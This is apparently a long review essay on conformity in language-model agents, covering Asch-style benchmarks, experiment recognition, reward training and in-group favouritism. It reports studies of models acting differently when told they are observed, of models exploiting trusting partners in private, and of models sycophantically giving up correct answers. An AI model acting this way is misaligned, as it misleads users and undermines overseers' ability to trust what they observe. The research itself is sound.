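- The sunk cost effect is the tendency to continue a failing project because of what it has already cost.

In the table, 0 means no effect, and the model had no assigned personality:

| Effect | People | Textbook task, unnamed | Textbook task, named | Invented task, unnamed | Invented task, named |
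|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conformity | 0.37 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 | 0.39 |
| Anchoring | 0.49 | 0 | 0 | 0.95 | 1.01 |
| Framing | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 0.79 |
| Sunk cost | 0.35 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Telling gpt-oss-120B that it was in a study of anchoring or sunk costs did not make it show the effect, so naming an experiment does not always make the model behave like a textbook subject. In the sunk cost task, the model was told outright that continuing had poor prospects and that stopping was cheaper, so the answer may have been too clear for any script to change.

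Framing is a more revealing case than conformity. The word "conformity" describes a behaviour, so a model could obey it without knowing anything about Asch. The word "framing" does not specify which option to choose. To produce the effect, the model had to know that subjects in such studies avoid risk when they hear about gains and seek it when they hear about losses, which favours learned knowledge of the experiment over plain instruction-following. The effect was also larger on the invented scenario than on the textbook one, so the model was not simply repeating the published numbers. Bose suggests that the model may have learned the general pattern and enacted it more freely where no memorised answer constrained it. But each version used a single scenario, so the difference between 0.62 and 0.79 may come from the two stories.

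Anchoring fits the evidence view instead. The suggested number did not affect the model's answer when the model could already answer correctly, but the answer matched it almost exactly when the quantity was invented and the suggestion was the only information available.

In the remaining experiment, the model was asked to divide points between its own group and another, and it often refused. On the textbook version with the study named, it refused 23.8 per cent of the time without a personality, but only about 2 per cent with either personality. The trials it answered are therefore a different selection in each condition, so comparing favouritism between conditions is not very informative.

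### Models that recognise the experiment unprompted

Models can often work out what a conformity experiment is testing even when the prompt doesn't name it, as PsyAgentBench's prompts do but those of real studies seldom do. The September 2026 version of *The PIMMUR Principles* reports an audit of 576 simulation studies from 350 papers. The researchers gave the studies' instructions to six recent models, including GPT-5.6-Terra and Claude Sonnet 5, and asked what each simulation was meant to show. The models answered correctly in 65.2 per cent of cases overall, and in about 84 per cent of cases for studies of conformity and peer influence. Older models had recognised 50.8 per cent of a smaller set, so the problem appears to grow as models improve.

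The six models also judged that 50.6 per cent of the prompts contained unnecessary steering toward the expected result. This figure is less reliable, because the models agreed only moderately with human judges on a sample and tended to count an assigned personality as steering when the human judges did not.

An agent that recognises an experiment when asked about it may not act on that knowledge during the task. The same paper comes closer to testing this with a simulation of friendship and enmity among three agents. A theory from the 1940s holds that such groups settle into stable patterns, for example when two friends share an enemy. When the prompt stated the relationships openly, 60.7 per cent of groups reached a pattern the theory calls balanced, and agents cited the theory by name in their reasoning. When the agents had to infer the relationships from conversation, the share was 34.4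 per cent. The researchers then introduced their changes separately. Letting the agents talk made almost no difference, but hiding the theory lowered the balanced share by 26 percentage points, because the agents had been following a theory they knew.

A similar test of the herd effect is less decisive. In the original study, the prompt listed how many other agents had chosen each option. In the repeat, the agents had to infer the others' opinions from a round-table discussion. The odds that an agent changed its answer were about 1.5 times as high with the original prompt. But a discussion also makes the majority view harder to see, which could make even an agent that simply weighed evidence switch less often. The result therefore does not show how much of the original effect came from agents recognising the experiment.

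*Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage* (Barrie and Törnberg, 2025) raises the same difficulty about an earlier naming-game experiment by Flint Ashery and colleagues, in which whole populations of agents settled on one symbol. Barrie and Törnberg gave the game's description to 14 models, ten times each, and asked whether it resembled a known theory. Most models identified a coordination game and said that the best move after a match was to repeat the choice. Many also predicted that the game would end in agreement. The results would be identical whether the agents formed a convention or reproduced what they knew about conventions. Barrie and Törnberg think that disguising the symbols would not help, because models could still recognize the game from its structure. Distinguishing the two explanations would require a wholly new game or control over the training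 text.

Flint Ashery, Aiello and Baronchelli (2025), in *Reply to "Emergent LLM behaviors are observationally equivalent to data leakage"*, argue that knowing the game does not tell an agent which symbol the population will adopt. When they asked the models how many opponents they faced, every answer was one, although each agent met many partners. An agent that kept its first successful symbol, as the models recommended, would have hindered agreement across the population, because different pairs start with different symbols. Small groups of agents that never changed their symbol could also overturn an established convention, which would not happen if the agents were reproducing a memorized outcome. In populations of Llama 3.1 70B, the convention sometimes changed without any such agents.

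This is a good defence of the naming game but not of an Asch experiment. The naming game has no published winner for an agent to reproduce, while the best-known fact about Asch's experiment is that the subject gives in. Flint Ashery and colleagues accept this kind of limit. They chose a game without a known answer partly for that reason, and in informal tests on another game, most models said they had based their choices on the existing literature.

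Models trained only on historical text could test whether agents conform because they recall Asch's study. Researchers have begun to train such models, and *The PIMMUR Principles* proposes using them for social experiments. Asch first reported his study in 1951, so a model trained on nothing written after 1950 could not recall it. If that model still yielded to seven wrong peers, recall could not be the reason. It could still be following a general script, since novels had described people giving in to a crowd long before then.

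### Easy tasks and unnamed experiments

In PsyAgentBench, models seem to conform only when the prompt names the experiment. Bose therefore suggests that some of the conformity in earlier studies may have been compliance with the experiment's name. But there are good reasons not to extend the result very far.

Its tasks were easy. A model can compare the line lengths almost perfectly, so five wrong peers are unlikely to outweigh its own answer, and the evidence view also predicts independence. Models conform readily in harder or more open tasks that name no experiment. Rajasekaran and Vasileiou, for instance, told their models only that they were seeing answers "from other participants answering this question", and all six models moved toward the group. The word "participants" hints at a study, so the models may still have recognized an experiment, but they could not have been responding to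 its name.

Those results are also hard to explain by recall of Asch. Some of his students agreed with the group even when its answer was off by seven inches, but the six recent models almost never followed the group to a word that clearly did not fit. A model acting the part of Asch's subject should sometimes have given in on the absurd answers too. A more general script could explain the difference, since people in stories go along with reasonable suggestions more often than with silly ones, but an explanation that flexible is harder to refute.

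Nobody yet knows how much of the named effect came from the name acting as an instruction. The clearest test would give the model a wrong label, for example by presenting the line task as a study of anchoring. If gpt-oss-120B still conformed, it would be responding to something in the task rather than the word "conformity". If it stopped, the name had probably worked as an instruction, much as a model may treat a role label such as "leader" as a description of how to act. This test could be run with Bose's benchmark but has not been yet.

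Experiments on people have the same weakness. *The PIMMUR Principles* reports that a 1959 study by the psychologist Martin Orne found an effect only among subjects who could state the experimenter's hypothesis, and that economics students are more likely than others to reach the outcome that theory predicts in coordination games. A person who works out what the experimenter expects may do it even without having been taught about that experiment. The weakness is greater in experiments on models, because their training text probably includes the published results of almost every famous study.

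### When a script works like a motive

If a model plays an agreeable colleague so reliably that it approves every faulty plan its group proposes, the group's users suffer the same damage as if it had sought the group's approval. Shanahan and colleagues make this point about agents that can send email or spend money. They write that the difference between role-playing an agent that acts for itself and being one "starts to look a little moot," since a person tricked out of real money is no better off for learning that the agent was only playing a role.

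The difference still matters for prediction. A script depends on its cues, so scripted conformity should come and go as the prompt changes the character or the situation. If conformity comes from a motive, it should persist through such changes, and the agent should find new ways to satisfy the motive when the usual ones fail. In a group that admires members who disagree with it, an agent that seeks acceptance should start to disagree, while an agent that follows a simple script of giving in should go on agreeing. If agents lose points they were told to earn whenever they agree, an agent with a motive to belong should still agree sometimes, but less often as the penalty grows. An agent playing a role should do whatever its character would do, which may change with a single word in the prompt.

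A detailed enough script could imitate even this. A character in a novel can also want acceptance, make sacrifices for it and change tactics to get it, and a model that consistently played such a character would pass both tests. Marks and colleagues argue that a model has to represent the Assistant's preferences and goals in order to simulate it. If post-training made a wish for approval part of that character, the wish would appear in every conversation where the model plays the Assistant. Marks and colleagues leave open whether the character is the only source of goals. In one picture the model is like an operating system that runs the Assistant, and in another it has purposes of its own and uses the Assistant as a mask.

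A social motive does not require feelings, so a role that a model played in every context, even when it had to give something up, would count as one. The conformity in PsyAgentBench was much less stable than that. gpt-oss-120B did not conform until the prompt named the experiment, and one sentence about being comfortable with disagreement removed the conformity in all three models.

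## Third view: agents have something that works like a wish to belong

An agent might also follow a group because it tends to seek agreement for its own sake. A chess program pursues checkmate without feeling anything, and an agent could pursue acceptance in the same sense if it reliably did things likely to win acceptance, even when this hindered its other goals.

The case for such a social motive rests on changes that should not affect an agent that only weighs evidence. The peers have no special knowledge, but the agent learns that they will see its answer, that someone will judge it by that answer, or that it will work with them again. Each change could give the agent more to gain from acceptance or lose through rejection. If the agent also conforms more, acceptance itself seems to matter to the system that produces the answers. Deutsch and Gerard would have called this normative influence.

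### The vote between bananas and apples

Bito and colleagues tested all three changes in their imaginary meeting. They compared a named ballot with a secret one. In the other two comparisons, the ballot was always named and they added a sentence to it. One comparison varied whether they told the model that its vote would count in its performance review or that it would not. The other varied whether they described the peers as regular teammates who would keep working with the model or as temporary collaborators it would never work with again.

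A fourth comparison varies whether the peers have useful knowledge, that is, whether they have seen the room and noted its wall colour and lighting. A model that ignores even informed peers is probably not responding to the group at all.

The table shows whether each of the six models voted with its peers more often in the first version of each comparison than in the second:

| Model | Named ballot | Performance review | Continuing teammates | Informed peers |
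|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| GPT-4o-mini | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Gemini 2.5 | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 70B | yes | yes | already at 100% | yes |
| GPT-5.1 | no | yes, strongly | yes | yes |
| Llama 3.1 8B | no | no | no | no |

Four models conformed more when their vote was public. GPT-5.1 hardly reacted to the named ballot but conformed more once the prompt mentioned a review or future work with the same people. Llama 3.1 8B never conformed, even to informed peers, so its results are weak evidence about belonging in particular. Bito and colleagues conclude that up to five of the six models show normative conformity, and note that people also conform more when others will evaluate them.

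The GPT-5.1 result is weaker support for a wish to belong than it may seem. An agent that wants a good review and expects agreement to earn one will agree in order to get the review. An agent with a social motive in the full sense would value acceptance even when nothing else depended on it. The model also loses nothing by changing its vote, because the prompt assigned its preference, neither fruit is correct, and no other goal suffers.

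The model may also take the wording of each condition as a hint. The prompt is only a few lines long, so a line about a performance review stands out, and a model trained to work out what people want may conclude that the line is supposed to affect its vote. It could also be continuing a familiar office story in which people vote with the team when their review depends on it. Bito and colleagues did not include a condition in which the review rewarded independent judgement. Such a condition would help, because an agent seeking a good review would then vote against its peers, while one seeking their acceptance would still lean toward them.

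The control sentences may themselves have affected conformity. Llama 3.1 70B already voted with its peers every time under the plain named ballot, so mentioning a review could not raise its conformity. It still conformed more when told of a review than when told there would be none, presumably because ruling out a review lowered its conformity. Part of the difference in other models may also come from the reassurance that there would be no review, rather than from the pressure of expecting one.

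The number of repetitions is misleading too. Bito and colleagues ran each prompt 120 times, but they set GPT-4o, GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 2.5 to temperature 0, at which a model always picks the most probable next word. The same prompt then gives almost the same answer every time, so for these models 120 runs amount to little more than two observations, one with peers who favour bananas and one with peers who favour apples. If the runs were independent, a conformity rate of 60 per cent would have a margin of error of about nine percentage points. When they repeat one another, the average of the two cases is almost certain to be 0, 50 or 100 per cent.

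A low temperature also exaggerates small changes. Suppose a model gives the peers' fruit a probability of 45 per cent under a secret ballot and 55 per cent under a named one. Its conformity rate would jump from 0 to 100 per cent at temperature 0, and from 12 to 88 per cent at 0.1, the setting for both Llama models. But a model that moved from 5 to 40 per cent would seem not to have reacted. The direction of these results is therefore more informative than their size, and a "no" in the table may hide a real shift.

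Bellina and colleagues found an effect in the same direction in most of the image models they tested. These models conformed more when told that other participants would see their answer, on tasks that had a right answer.

### Cooperating in public, and writing for an observer

Studies of other behaviour also find that models act differently when the prompt says someone is watching. *SODE* (Jung, Oh and colleagues, 2026) tested whether agents protect their reputation in the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing the other's choice. Each player gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. In a single round, defecting therefore earns more whatever the other player does.

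Each agent played one round against a stranger whose public score, from −5 to +5, summed up how cooperative that player had recently been. In half of 1,000 trials, the prompt said that the agent's own choice would be recorded and shown to future opponents. In the other half, the choice was anonymous. Concern for one's image is the difference in cooperation rates:

$$E = p(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{public}) - p(\text{cooperate} \mid \text{private})$$

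The difference was 11.6 percentage points for three small reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. It was 3.9 points for two models that answer without one, which could easily arise by chance in a comparison of this size. These two models even cooperated more in private at some of the opponent's scores.

The prompt in the public condition also gave the scoring rule, plus one point for cooperating and minus one for defecting, which comes close to telling the agent which choice is good. A good reputation was also useful, because both groups of models cooperated much more with high-scoring opponents than with low-scoring ones, by 53 points in the reasoning models and 37 in the others. Even an agent that cared only about its total points would therefore want a good score if it expected to play again. The reasoning models also sometimes defected more against an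 opponent with a perfect score of 5 than against one with a score of 4, but only in private. Jung and colleagues read this as a tendency to exploit trusting partners when it does no harm to the agent's reputation, which looks more like calculation than a wish to be accepted.

In *AI Knows When It's Being Watched*, Covas and Hidalgo Toledo (2026) addressed a weakness of such experiments, that words like "observed" and "evaluated" could affect a model whatever the sentence means. They ran 100 debates in which four copies of GPT-5.2 discussed whether AI is conscious. Some groups read that researchers were observing and evaluating them, and others read the same words in a statement that no one was. In a further version, an automated AI system did the monitoring. From the first round to the last, the ratio of distinct words to total words rose by about 24 to 25 per cent under human monitoring,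 22 per cent under AI monitoring, and 18 per cent when the researchers were only an audience that did not evaluate.

The models therefore responded to what the sentences meant. But the study measured the agents' writing style, not whether they agreed with one another more. The audience groups also wrote the longest messages, which may explain part of the difference, because the ratio usually falls as a text gets longer and common words repeat. An agent that writes more formally for an evaluator may simply be following a convention of formal writing.

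### Looking for the motive in the network

If normative and informational conformity have different causes, the difference might show up inside the model. Bito and colleagues looked for it in Llama 3.1 70B, the only model whose internal activity they analysed. A network processes a prompt in a series of layers, and each layer produces a long list of numbers called activations. The researchers recorded these just before the model wrote the first word of its vote. For each layer $l$ they subtracted the activations without a condition from those with it:

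$$\Delta h_l = h_l^{\text{with}} - h_l^{\text{without}}$$

They did this once for the named ballot against the secret one, and once for informed peers against uninformed ones. They then compared the two differences by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when they point in opposite directions. The similarity was negative up to roughly layer 25 and rose sharply only in the last five layers, where the model prepares its output. Bito and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of conformity may have different internal mechanisms even though they produce the same vote.

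The method cannot separate differences in mechanism from differences in wording. One comparison changes a sentence about ballots, and the other changes a sentence about wall colour and lighting. Sentences about different subjects would produce different activations even in a model that never conformed. A control could describe the named ballot in two different ways and compare the resulting changes in activations. If those changes were as dissimilar as the two in the experiment, the result would reflect only the wording.

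Zhang and Chen (2026), in *Human-like Social Compliance in Large Language Models*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion from a similar measurement. They compared pressure from three agreeing agents with sycophancy, the tendency of a model to agree with its user even when the user is wrong. In three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, both kinds of pressure moved the activations in similar directions, which they interpret as a shared "compliance subspace", though in one of the models, InternLM3, the two shifts ran mainly along different axes. But both kinds of pressure pushed the model toward a wrong answer, so the activations may have moved together because the model was preparing to give that answer, whatever the social reason.

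*Silent Dissent* reports a stricter test. Ni and Zou used questions with a hidden intermediate step, such as the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia stands. No one in the conversation names Spain, so any trace of it in the activations comes from the model's own processing. For each model, they chose the layers and fixed their predictions before collecting test data, and they compared the country with an unrelated control. In three of four models, agents that gave in to peers with a wrong answer still represented the original country more strongly than the control.

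The researchers then hid the agent's earlier answer and found the trace in all four models. The network can therefore work out "Spain" from the question alone while it states the majority's answer, so the trace need not be a private disagreement. Hiding the answer also raised the share of questions on which Qwen3.5-4B gave in from 8 to 89 per cent. Deutsch and Gerard's subjects had been similarly hard to sway once they had written down their own judgments. The Qwen result suggests that seeing its earlier answer can make a model less likely to give in, though a model can keep to its earlier text for consistency without any concern for what others think.

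### How training on approval could produce such a disposition

If agents have a disposition to seek acceptance, its most obvious source is the part of post-training that rewards answers people like. Sycophancy toward users is the closest known parallel.

Developers show raters pairs of answers and ask which one is better. A second model, the reward model, learns to predict these choices and gives every answer a score. Training then makes high-scoring answers more probable. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analysed an idealised version of this step, in which the new probability of an answer $y$ is proportional to its old probability times a factor that depends on its score $r(y)$:

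$$\pi_{\text{new}}(y) \propto \pi_{\text{old}}(y)\, e^{\beta r(y)}$$

The number $\beta$ sets how strongly the training favours higher-scoring answers. Suppose a user has a false belief and the model would agree with it 30 per cent of the time before this step. If every agreeing answer scores half a point higher than every correcting one, and $\beta$ is 2, the odds of agreeing are multiplied by $e^1$, or about 2.7, and the share of agreeing answers rises to 54 per cent. With the same scores, a model that agreed only 1 per cent of the time would rise to 2.7 per cent. If the correcting answers score half a point higher instead, the share falls from 30 to 14 per cent. The training can therefore greatly strengthen an existing tendency to agree, but it changes little in a model that rarely agrees with the false belief.

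Shapira and colleagues then checked whether real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions from an existing sycophancy benchmark, in versions where the user suggests a wrong answer or doubts the model's first one. For each question they collected 64 agreeing and 64 correcting replies and scored them with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on roughly 30 to 40 per cent of the questions. Sampling several replies and keeping the highest-scoring one made agreement more common on these questions and less common on the rest, so reward for approval does not push toward agreement everywhere. Raters may prefer agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake.

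Evidence from the stages of real training makes approval a less likely main cause. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Blame The Preferences*, tested three open models of 3 to 8 billion parameters whose developers had released a copy after each stage. The first copy has only learned to predict text. The second has also learned to imitate example answers to instructions, and the third has learned from raters' preferences. Averaged over the three models, the rates of sycophancy were as follows:

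| Sycophancy (%) | Text prediction | Example answers | Raters' preferences | Released model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gives up a correct answer after a rebuttal | 67.8 | 54.9 | 52.3 | 52.1 |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 71.7 | 85.4 | 88.5 | 92.9 |
| Protects the user's self-image when giving advice | 47.2 | 78.3 | 78.6 | 78.4 |

Most of the increase in the last two rows came from the example answers. The preference stage raised sycophancy in only four of nine comparisons, by an average of 4.2 points. One of the largest late rises was in how often the model OLMo 3 agreed with users' opinions. It came after a further stage that rewards answers a program can check, so raters' approval did not cause it. These are small models, and the largest commercial ones may have learned more from raters. But if agents learn to be agreeable by imitating agreeable examples, their agreeableness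 looks more like a learned manner of speaking than a pursuit of approval.

One form of sycophancy does seem to begin in post-training, but another appears earlier. In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) measured 13 versions of models from five families and separated two behaviours that most studies combine. One is deference to a claim that appears alongside the question, such as a professor's opinion that the answer is B. Every model without post-training already did this, and gave a professor more weight than an unreliable source. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) cites research that found a similar response to suggested answers within the first few billion tokens of a model's training on text.

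The second behaviour is giving up an answer when the user objects. When the user said only "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", models without post-training mostly kept their answers. Every post-trained model gave up its answer more often than its predecessor, however sure it had been. When the objection named another answer, most post-trained models gave up firmly held answers nearly as often as loosely held ones. An agent that weighed evidence should have kept its firmly held answers more often, so Yao and colleagues call this compliance with a disagreement.

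A bare objection contains little except disapproval, so models giving in to one is the best evidence that training can teach a model to avoid disapproval. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* reports that bare objections and stated opinions work partly through different components. In Llama 3.1 8B, only four of the ten most influential early components were the same for both. Some of those that acted only after a bare objection suppressed the model's original correct answer. Bare objections overturned 38.6 per cent of that model's answers but only 0.8 per cent of Gemma 2 9B's. A model could also give in because users who object in ordinary conversations are often right.

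Yang and colleagues found that models without post-training gave up correct answers most often, which seems to contradict Yao and colleagues. But the rebuttals in Yang's study grew more elaborate and eventually included justifications and citations, so the models had new material to follow. Yao's team also points out that whether a model changes its answer depends on how firmly it held that answer as well as on how far the user's message moved it, and models usually become firmer in post-training.

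All of this concerns users rather than groups of peers. Zhang and Chen found that, across 15 models, those that yielded more often to a single authoritative user also yielded more often to three agreeing agents. The correlation explained 31 per cent of the variation between models, so a model's sycophancy is an unreliable guide to its conformity. The correlation is also what one would expect if some models were less sure of their answers and so yielded more to both users and peers.

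### Agreeing in public and in private

If an agent has something that works like a wish to belong, it should agree with the group in public, where agreement can win acceptance, but keep its own answer in private. An agent persuaded by evidence should change its answer in both settings.

*Phantom Consensus* (2026) reports such a gap in nine models. After ambiguous public signals from their peers, agents abandoned private judgments that were otherwise reliable, and groups agreed on outcomes that their members did not privately support. But the agents also misjudged what the others privately thought, so they may have taken the signals as evidence of a real majority and agreed with it without any wish to please it.

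*Believed but Not Said* (2026) found the reverse when it compared each agent's public position with its private answer in every round. When someone kept repeating a false claim, agents adopted it in private but rarely endorsed it in public. The paper also notes that in most earlier studies of this kind, agents agreed in the discussion but kept or returned to their own view in private. Repetition may change what an agent concludes without changing what it says, while a visible majority does the opposite. Neither pattern is enough to show that an agent wants acceptance, but private agreement without public endorsement is much harder to explain that way, because an agent seeking acceptance has no reason to hide its agreement.

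## Does it matter who the majority are?

If an agent agrees with its peers to gain acceptance, it should agree more often with its own group, because agreeing with a group it does not belong to should gain it less. Experimenters can test this by keeping the peers' answers the same and changing only the group that the peers belong to.

An agent that only weighs evidence should ignore the name of its peers' group unless the name indicates how reliable they are. Calling a peer "blue" or "green" does not change how often it is right. If an empty label changes how much a model conforms, the model is responding to more than the evidence. This would not show that the model wants to belong to a group, because it could have learned the pattern from novels, news reports and forum threads in which people trust insiders and doubt outsiders.

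### Insiders and outsiders in experiments on people

In 1971 the psychologist Henri Tajfel and colleagues found that people favour their own group even when the basis for the group is trivial. They divided participants by criteria such as which abstract painter they preferred, then had them distribute rewards among anonymous members of both groups. Participants gave more to their own group, sometimes even when another split would have earned that group more. Psychologists call this setup the minimal-group design because the members share no history or beliefs and never meet.

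Abrams, Wetherell and colleagues (1990), in *Knowing what to think by knowing who you are*, varied the majority's group membership in Asch's line task. They introduced the confederates to psychology students as either fellow psychology students or students of ancient history. When subjects answered in public, they conformed on 58 per cent of the critical trials with their own group and on 8 per cent with the other. When they answered in private, they conformed less with their own group and more with the other. Answering in public therefore increased conformity only when the majority was the subjects' own group, as a wish for acceptance would predict.

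The labels in that experiment were not quite meaningless, because subjects may have thought psychology students more competent at a psychology experiment, as Ušto, Drače and Hadžiahmetović (2019) point out in *Replication of the "Asch Effect" in Bosnia and Herzegovina*. They repeated the test with Bosniak students in Sarajevo, using five confederates presented as Bosniaks, as Serbs or without an ethnic label. Ethnicity has no bearing on the length of a line, yet conformity was 52.3 per cent with Bosniaks, 35.3 per cent without a label and 15.8 per cent with Serbs. Nine of the 25 subjects in the Bosniak condition followed the group on all 12 critical trials, compared with one of 30 in the Serb condition. But these labels also carried meaning, because Bosniaks and Serbs had fought a war in the 1990s and subjects may have been reacting to old hostility.

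Other studies of people found a much smaller gap between conformity to one's own group and conformity to outsiders. In Stallen, Smidts and Sanfey's *Peer influence* (2013), participants' judgments matched those of their own group on 67.8 per cent of trials and those of other groups on 65.4 per cent. *An fMRI study on the neural correlates of social conformity* cites Bond and Smith's meta-analysis of Asch experiments, in which people conformed less to outsiders, but the difference was not significant after controlling for culture, gender and study date. A model that copies people could therefore show a large gap or almost none.

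Psychologists disagree about why people conform more to their own group. Self-categorization theory, which John Turner and colleagues developed in the 1980s, holds that people treat agreement within their own group as a sign that an answer is correct. On that account, an insider's opinion seems like better evidence than an outsider's, so a person can follow the group without seeking its approval. *Social Influence and Group Identity* (Spears, 2021) reviews this explanation and its rivals.

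### Blue and green models

Soffer and colleagues gave group labels to the 12 open-weight models, which came from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families and had between 3 and 72 billion parameters. Without labels, the models' average conformity rate was 13.3 per cent. The seven scripted peers again all gave the same wrong answer, without reasons. One sentence in the system prompt stated the model's group, and a label after each peer's name showed that peer's group.

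The researchers used three kinds of label. The first divided participants into Group Blue and Group Green without any explanation. The others separated AI assistants from humans, and the model's own family from GPT models. The conformity rates were:

| Label | Majority from the model's own group (%) | Majority from the other group (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Blue or Green | 16.4 | 4.2 |
| AI or human | 17.4 | 11.8 |
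| Own model family or GPT | 16.4 | 6.9 |
| Average | 16.7 | 7.6 |

The two columns give the cleanest comparison because their prompts differ only in the labels on the peers. With colour labels, a model followed its own group almost four times as often as the other group, although the colours meant nothing. Swapping the colours barely changed the result. An agent that only weighed evidence should not have favoured its own group.

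The models followed a majority labelled as GPT about half as often as an unlabelled one, which is harder to explain on the evidence view than it seems. Most of the 12 models are small, and a model that knew anything about GPT models would have reason to think them at least as capable as itself, so it should have followed the GPT majority more readily.

The models discounted outsiders more than they favoured insiders. Compared with an unlabelled majority, a majority labelled as the model's own family raised conformity by 3.5 percentage points on average, while one labelled as the other group lowered it by 5.6. The rise for the model's own family was not statistically significant, mainly because Llama-3.2-3B, the most conformist model without labels, conformed less whenever the majority was labelled.

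Human majorities are the exception. Models followed them 11.8 per cent of the time, a rate statistically indistinguishable from the unlabelled one. Soffer and colleagues suggest that models may have learned deference in post-training or, more simply, that they assume unlabelled participants in a study are human, so the label adds no information. The second explanation fits the rest of the row better, because models trained to defer to people should have followed human majorities most, but they followed AI majorities more.

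### The ally who makes things worse

In some trials, the fourth of the seven peers gave the correct answer. For example, when asked to classify a student's proposal about light and plant growth, six AI assistants called it a theory and one human correctly called it a hypothesis. If the subject model treated the peers as evidence, the human's answer should have made it less likely to say "theory".

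When the wrong majority came from the model's own group, adding a correct ally from the other group raised conformity from 16.7 to 21.4 per cent. When the majority came from the other group, an ally from the model's own group lowered conformity from 7.6 to 5.2 per cent. An ally from the same group as the majority changed little in either case, and an unlabelled ally left average conformity almost unchanged, at 14.1 per cent.

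A model that weighs evidence could produce this pattern only if it believed that outsiders were usually wrong, and nothing in the prompt supports that belief about Group Green. If the models hold this belief, they most likely learned it from stories and discussions in which people distrust outsiders. In that case, the evidence view and the script view describe the same process, since the belief would determine how much weight a peer receives and the script would explain where the belief came from.

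Soffer and colleagues also replaced the group labels with safety credentials, such as "safety-aligned system" and "unaligned system". When the prompt did not mention the model's own standing, conformity was 19.6 per cent with a wrong majority that had the credential and 6.2 per cent with one that lacked it. Such a credential has little to do with scientific knowledge, but it does suggest a carefully built system. When the model itself lacked the credential, its conformity to a majority that also lacked it rose toward the unlabelled rate but never above it, and the models still followed the credentialed majority more. How trustworthy the peers sounded apparently influenced the models more than whether they belonged to the same group.

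### What reasoning removes

When the models reasoned before answering, the effects of the labels mostly disappeared. The models conformed to a majority from their own group 8.1 per cent of the time and to one from the other group 5.6 per cent of the time, and neither rate differed significantly from the unlabelled rate of 6.7 per cent. The gap between the groups would have narrowed somewhat anyway, since lower rates leave less room for differences, but the ratio of the two rates also fell, from 2.2 to about 1.4. A small gap remained for the colour labels (8.0 against 4.8 per cent), and an ally from the models' own group still helped them resist a majority of outsiders.

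Soffer and colleagues interpret the results as bias without a motive. They argue that a language model has no group to belong to and no reputation to protect, so it probably learned the bias from text, and that such a habit would be easier to override by reasoning than an evolved drive. Models without post-training already write more warmly about insiders and with more hostility about outsiders, which supports this account.

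The argument is plausible but incomplete. Training could have created a disposition that serves no present need of the model. Reasoning can also restrain a motive, as when people think before siding with their friends. And each trial was a single exchange with scripted peers who would never see the answer, so the models had nothing to gain from acceptance and the design could not show whether they would seek it.

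### Ten rounds of sharing points

In *Why LLM Agents Favor Their Group*, Chen (2026) gave agents built on 15 OpenAI models and three Claude models a shared past before testing them. Eight agents formed two groups with arbitrary names. In each of ten rounds, every agent divided ten points between one member of its own group and one member of the other, and kept a log of the allocations that involved it. The agents then made single decisions, each in a fresh session with or without the log. Chen measured favouritism as the points given to the insider minus the points given to the outsider, so 10 means the insider received everything.

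Earlier minimal-group studies of language models used a version of the task where the agent could not keep any points. In that version, the group label alone produced a median favouritism of about 6 points among the 12 models that responded strongly to it. When agents could keep points for themselves, the median fell to about 2. Chen concludes that models act out their group membership when doing so takes no points from them, and largely stop when it does.

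Part of that drop occurs because an agent that keeps points has fewer left to favour anyone with. In one test, the agents kept about four points and showed an effect of about 2.6, which is still a clear tilt in how they divided the other six. Labels therefore lose some influence when agents must give up points they could keep, but the loss is probably smaller than the raw drop.

When agents could keep points, their shared past mattered more than the label. GPT-5.6 Terra's favouritism was 7.75 points higher with the log than with the label alone. The difference was only 0.43 points in the version where agents couldn't keep points, where the label had already pushed favouritism almost to its maximum. The effect extended to strangers who had one of the group names but did not appear in any of the ten rounds.

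Agents still favoured insiders when Chen hid the group labels, which earlier researchers had taken as a sign of lasting bias. When Chen then gave the same two candidates new names, the favouritism fell to about zero on 14 of the 15 OpenAI models. The agents had therefore recognised individuals whose group they remembered.

### Copying a group that favours the other side

To find out what the agents took from their past, Chen replaced the real logs with invented ones. In one, each group favoured itself. In another, everyone split the points evenly, and in a third the agent's own group favoured the other group. A fourth log showed groups that favoured themselves, but the particular insider in the test had always been stingy to the agent and the particular outsider generous. Favouritism in points, with the labels hidden, was as follows:

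| Model | Groups favour themselves | Even splits | Own group favours the other | Stingy insider, generous outsider |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 mini | 6.0 | 1.2 | −5.0 | 4.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | 6.4 | 0.8 | −6.4 | −1.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 9.0 | 0.2 | −9.0 | −8.9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 5.6 | 0.0 | −6.7 | −7.5 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 5.7 | 0.0 | −5.9 | −4.8 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.8 | 0.0 | −3.2 | −4.0 |

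All 18 models favoured outsiders after reading that their own group did so. A model repeating Tajfel's result would have favoured its own group regardless, so recall of that literature does not explain the behaviour. Most models also put an individual's record above group membership (last column). The exceptions were the four smallest OpenAI models and Claude Haiku 4.5, whose score was close to zero.

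GPT-6 Astra split the points evenly in 590 of 592 replies in the live rounds. This fairness reinforced itself, because every copy began with an even split and then continued the pattern it saw in its group. When Chen showed it a log of biased groups, it became biased. It followed the other agents' recorded choices (5.0 points) and hardly responded to its own past choices (0.2). Claude Opus 5.5 copied generosity toward the other group but mostly did not copy favouritism toward its own group.

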